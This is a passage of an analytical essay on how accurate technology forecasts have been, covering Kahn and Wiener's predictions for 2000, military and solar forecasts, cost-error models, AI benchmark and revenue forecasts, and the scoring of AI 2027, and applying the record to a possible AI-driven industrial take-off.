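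The essay did adjust for this in places. For example, it assumed that a world on the way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's. But it gave the cost of running AI only a 16% chance of falling far enough, partly because the authors doubted that AI would quickly make chips more efficient. That number also depends on a high estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. By Binder's more recent and far more favourable estimate, a server would cost less than $2 an hour for each worker it replaced, excluding electricity, even if it lasted only one working year.

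Even if the algorithms, fast learning and low running costs were all certain, the essay's estimates for the remaining seven steps would give only about a 10% chance. Much of the remaining doubt comes from robots, chips, power, regulation and war. Each of those estimates deserves its own argument, and a reader who rejects the 0.4% because ten steps is too many still has to decide how likely each step is.

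The method is also better suited to estimating whether a deadline will be met than how long something will take. If a war delayed transformative AGI from 2042 to 2045, the essay would count that as a failure, even though the delay was only three years. Adding up possible delays makes more sense for forecasting how long a take-off lasts. Suppose a build-up has ten stages, one after another, and each has a 20% chance of running two years late. The chance of finishing on schedule is only 11%, but the average delay is four years.

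## How earlier forecasts turned out

If Amara's law holds, old technology forecasts should have been too optimistic about the next few years and too pessimistic about the next few decades. Researchers have scored several large collections of forecasts, but most of these studies only counted how many forecasts came true. There is much less evidence on whether the failed forecasts were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

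### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and counted it as accurate if its average rating fell in the top two grades. About 45% were accurate by this standard, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

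The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected far more than 45%. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, at odds between one to five and five to one, or a chance of 17% to 83%, so they presumably gave each item on the main list a chance above 83%. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, though some forecasts were ambiguous and nobody had asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations seemed.

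The failed forecasts were all too early, but errors in the other direction would hardly have shown up with this method. Kahn and Wiener forecast that each innovation would exist by 2000, so a forecast could fail only if the innovation hadn't appeared by then. An innovation that arrived in 1975 counted as a success even if they had privately expected it in 1999.

### Military technology in 2020

The most favourable long-range study is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two leaders of the US Army Research Laboratory. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists gave each forecast they knew enough about a score from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76.

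Forecasts about sensing, communication, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as a success, 36 of the 38 information forecasts succeeded, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. Albright had found a similar gap in Kahn and Wiener's list, where about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. He suggested computers were easier to forecast because their falling cost and rising power were already obvious in 1967.

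The standard for success was low, however. A technology counted if one system in any country had passed its final tests, was on sale or was in experimental use. By that standard, a 1990s forecast of humanoid robots would already be correct, although few of them do factory work. The forecasts were also scored two years before they came due, so a few technologies might still have arrived in time.

Kott and Perconti also review earlier studies, whose results depend heavily on what counts as being right:

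| Forecasts | Years ahead | Counted as right if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's innovations | 33 | Experts judged that it had happened | 45% |
| Military technologies | 20–29 | One working system existed | 0.76 average score |
| Mental health care | 30 | The outcome matched | 72% |
| Technology events, shorter range | 1–10 | It happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
| Technology events, longer range | 11 or more | It happened close to the predicted year | 14% |

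The last two rows, from a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, are the most relevant to forecasts of how long something will take. "Close" meant within 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year, so a twenty-year forecast counted as close if the event came after 14 to 26 years. People were evidently much better at predicting that a technology would exist than at predicting when it would arrive.

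None of these results tests the second half of Amara's law, which says that people underestimate a technology's effects in the long run. Such underestimates would show up in technologies that appeared but that nobody had forecast. Kott and Perconti note that they didn't count those technologies, and that this gap is common in the field.

### Cultured meat and solar power

Cultured meat, which producers grow from animal cells, came much later than its supporters predicted. In 2021, Neil Dullaghan of the research group Rethink Priorities collected 273 public predictions about it, mostly from the industry. Of the 84 that had come due, 75 were wrong. The industry did make progress, so the predictions may have been wrong only about the timing. That would fit Amara's law, but nobody will know until cultured meat either becomes common or fails.

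Solar power, by contrast, grew faster than forecast. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. That increase is 3.4 doublings. The agency's projection implied about six years for each doubling, but each took about two.

The agency says its scenarios explore what given policies would lead to, so they aren't quite forecasts. But the error was part of a wider pattern. *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis (Wagenvoort, 2026), says energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions.

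Solar panels show that physical products don't always fall behind forecasts. They already worked in 2009, and manufacturers could expand by building more of the same kind of factory. Cultured meat companies still had to find out how to make their product cheaply in large quantities. General-purpose robots today are closer to cultured meat. Once one works reliably, solar panels may be the better comparison.

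Official scenarios don't underestimate every clean technology. Wagenvoort expects more solar power in 2050 than nearly all the scenarios in the UN climate panel's latest report, but less wind power than many of them.

### How errors grow with the horizon

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2012) tested six forecasting rules by using earlier data on 62 technologies to predict their later costs. The most accurate was Wright's law, or the experience curve, which ties cost to total past production. A general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as accurate. The two rules give almost the same forecasts when production grows exponentially, as it tended to do.

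The researchers measured error on a logarithmic scale, so that forecasting double the true cost counts as equally wrong as forecasting half. The square root of this error rose in a straight line with the forecast horizon, typically by 2.5% a year. Doubling the horizon therefore multiplies the logarithmic error by up to four. If ten-year forecasts were typically 20% too high, twenty-year forecasts could be about twice the true cost (1.2⁴), and forty-year forecasts about 18 times the true cost (1.2¹⁶).

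Farmer and François Lafond later modelled the costs of 53 technologies as a steady trend with random shocks. In the simplest version of such a model, the shocks are independent and the forecaster estimates the trend from *m* years of data. The variance of the logarithmic error *h* years ahead is then:

σ²(h + h²/m)

Here σ is the size of a typical yearly shock. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from misjudging the trend. The second term is larger for forecasts more than twenty years ahead when there are twenty years of data, and for forecasts more than three years ahead when there are only three.

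The same arithmetic applies to anything with a noisy exponential trend, including production. Epoch's growth rate for humanoids covers three years, from 2022 to 2025. In this model, a ten-year forecast based on three years of data has a typical logarithmic error 70% larger than one based on twenty years. The model assumes that the trend never changes, which is doubtful for a product that most buyers still use for research and shows.

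The use of a new technology usually follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off at a ceiling. Forecasters estimate the ceiling by fitting such a curve to early data. Wagenvoort found that standard methods put the ceiling too low on average, and that the error can persist even when 30% of the curve is visible. These methods could therefore lead forecasters to underestimate long-run growth even without any psychological bias.

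Wagenvoort used 120 histories of technology adoption to build a forecasting method whose stated uncertainty matched its past errors. Its median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today. The 90% interval runs from 13,000 to 470,000 terawatt-hours, a 36-fold range, even though solar power is already well understood and in mass production.

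### Forecasts of AI

Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on risks to humanity. Some were subject experts and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier questions. On the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

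Superforecasters and experts both underestimated, by a wide margin, how well language models would score on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters were further off than the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Their good general record evidently didn't help much in a field changing so fast.

A later group did better over a shorter period. Around the end of 2024, 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, predicted where AI would stand a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

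| Measure at the end of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research (RE-Bench; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
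| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were unusually bullish. Half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Yet the group predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew 4.8-fold.

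AI revenue has beaten some forecasts and fallen short of others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, sketched a path in 2024 on which annual revenue would reach about $100 billion. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged revenue to be well behind that path, since the most generous estimate that spring was about $60 billion. At 2025's growth rate, though, revenue would grow from $60 billion to $100 billion in about four months, so the large shortfall in dollars would amount to only a short delay.

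AI has also progressed faster than forecast in mathematics, producing original proofs within a year of the joint statement that expected no independent discoveries by early 2029.

Since 2018, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions, counting 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. They did worse than the survey's benchmark forecasts, perhaps because most of them were not about test scores on a smooth trend.

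### Scoring AI 2027

*AI 2027* can't yet be scored on industry, because its robot build-up begins in 2028. Its authors have checked many of its earlier predictions, and these are some of the results:

| Prediction | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
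| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's distance behind the leader, mid-2026 | about 6 months | about 7 months |

The overall result depends on the averaging method. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo chose 65% of the predicted pace, an average that gives each category equal weight. Across the individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo distrust these higher numbers because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power.

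By August, when the authors put the pace at 70–90%, their largest error was about public attention, which had grown much less than they expected. In the scenario, the Chinese government also merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a priority by mid-2026. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that, as far as its authors could tell, this hadn't happened. The survey forecasters made a similar mistake about public concern. Both groups were roughly right about the technology but expected society to react to it much sooner than it did.

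One of the lowest scores was for how much AI speeds up AI research, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of the scenario. Their November update then put AI's contribution ahead of schedule. In Naam's figures for real work at OpenAI, however, the length of tasks that its systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* implied. Both findings may be correct, because the update relied on METR's estimate of how fast AI was improving overall, while Naam looked at how much messy work AI could finish alone.

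An assessment of a forecast's accuracy can also go out of date quickly. When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the team's model gave December 2028. In August 2026, he thought 2030 looked more accurate. Less than three months later, he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027.

More scoring by outsiders would help. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project, gives each prediction its own page with evidence for and against. But it uses the authors' own grades as one of its reference points, so its scores aren't fully separate from theirs.

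### Early and late, or software and hardware

None of these studies properly tests Amara's law, which would require comparing short-range and long-range forecasts of the same technology by the same people. The AI benchmark forecasts go against the first half of the law, that people overestimate a technology in the short run, because forecasts made one to three years ahead were about right or too cautious more often than they were too optimistic. Cultured meat fits the first half so far. The solar projection fits the second half, that people underestimate a technology in the long run, but it was already too low within seven years.

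A simpler explanation is that software advances faster than forecast and physical technology more slowly. The gaps that Albright and the Army study found support this, as do AI's results in mathematics and the long delays to driverless cars. Solar power is the main exception, and a large one, because it is a physical technology that beat forecasts. There is also an exception in software, where two separate groups expected too much progress on SWE-bench.

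The record fits better with a distinction between forecasts that extend an existing trend and forecasts that something will work for the first time. Computers in 1967, solar panels in 2009 and AI benchmarks in 2024 all had a measured trend, and people who extended it did fairly well. The worst underestimates came from assuming the trend would soon flatten. Hibernation and cheap cultured meat had no such trend, because nobody had a version that worked well enough to improve steadily. This explanation was fitted to known results, though, and a few cases can't establish it.

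If the same pattern holds for an industrial explosion, the likely error would depend on the stage. Forecasts of when the first truly capable robot will arrive are of a kind that usually turns out too early. Once such robots are in mass production, the usual mistake may be to expect growth to level off too soon. This is close to Amara's law, but the switch from overestimating to underestimating comes when the technology starts working well, which could be in three years or in thirty.

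### Famous failures and famous successes

Most people judge forecasting by well-known examples, which are a poor sample. In 2014, newspapers praised Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions as remarkably accurate, but Kott and Perconti knew of no study that had counted how many were right. If 1,000 people made five predictions apiece, each with an even chance of coming true, about 31 people would get all five right by luck, and those are the people others would hear about later.

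*AI 2027* owes some of its reputation to an earlier success. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like", which, according to Astral Codex Ten, could pass for a somewhat garbled history of the years that followed. But AI learned to play the board game Diplomacy years sooner than he predicted, and the effective AI propaganda he described didn't appear. Getting so much right over several years is still better evidence than one lucky guess, but many other people published forecasts in 2021, and few readers remember them.

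Famous failed forecasts are just as misleading, because people who think a technology is impossible or very distant rarely publish a date for it, so a collection of predictions contains mainly the optimists'. Companies also have a reason to promise early dates, since they need investors and staff. The cultured meat record therefore shows how far to trust a company's announcements about its own product, but is less useful for judging independent forecasts. Musk's missed targets for Optimus are likewise weak evidence against Binder's or Epoch's forecasts.

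Wagenvoort's historical data include only technologies whose adoption had followed a complete S-curve. That selection makes sense for studying the shape of the curve, but it leaves out products that stalled early. A forecaster who applies the method to humanoid robots therefore assumes that they will succeed.

### Machines that build machines

No past technology could build its own factories, so none of these records is a close precedent. Solar power grew fast with the rest of the economy supplying it, so even its record doesn't show whether all industries could grow that fast at once.

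The record is more useful for judging how uncertain the forecasts should be. The two ranges, two to four years and ten to twenty, each extend about a third above and below their midpoints, which is close to the window Fye and colleagues allowed. In their data, forecasts of up to ten years fell inside that window 38–39% of the time, and longer ones only 14%. If forecasts of an industrial take-off were only as accurate as ordinary technology forecasts, either range would more likely be wrong than right.

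The lower accuracy of long-range forecasts doesn't favour the two-to-four-year view of AI. Accuracy here means how often forecasts named the right period, and the misses could have been too early or too late. Those forecasts also ran from the day they were made, while most of the AI forecasts start at a milestone such as full automation. Leaving out the wait for that milestone removes one large source of error. But forecasters of ordinary technologies had similar cases to learn from, and AI forecasters have none.
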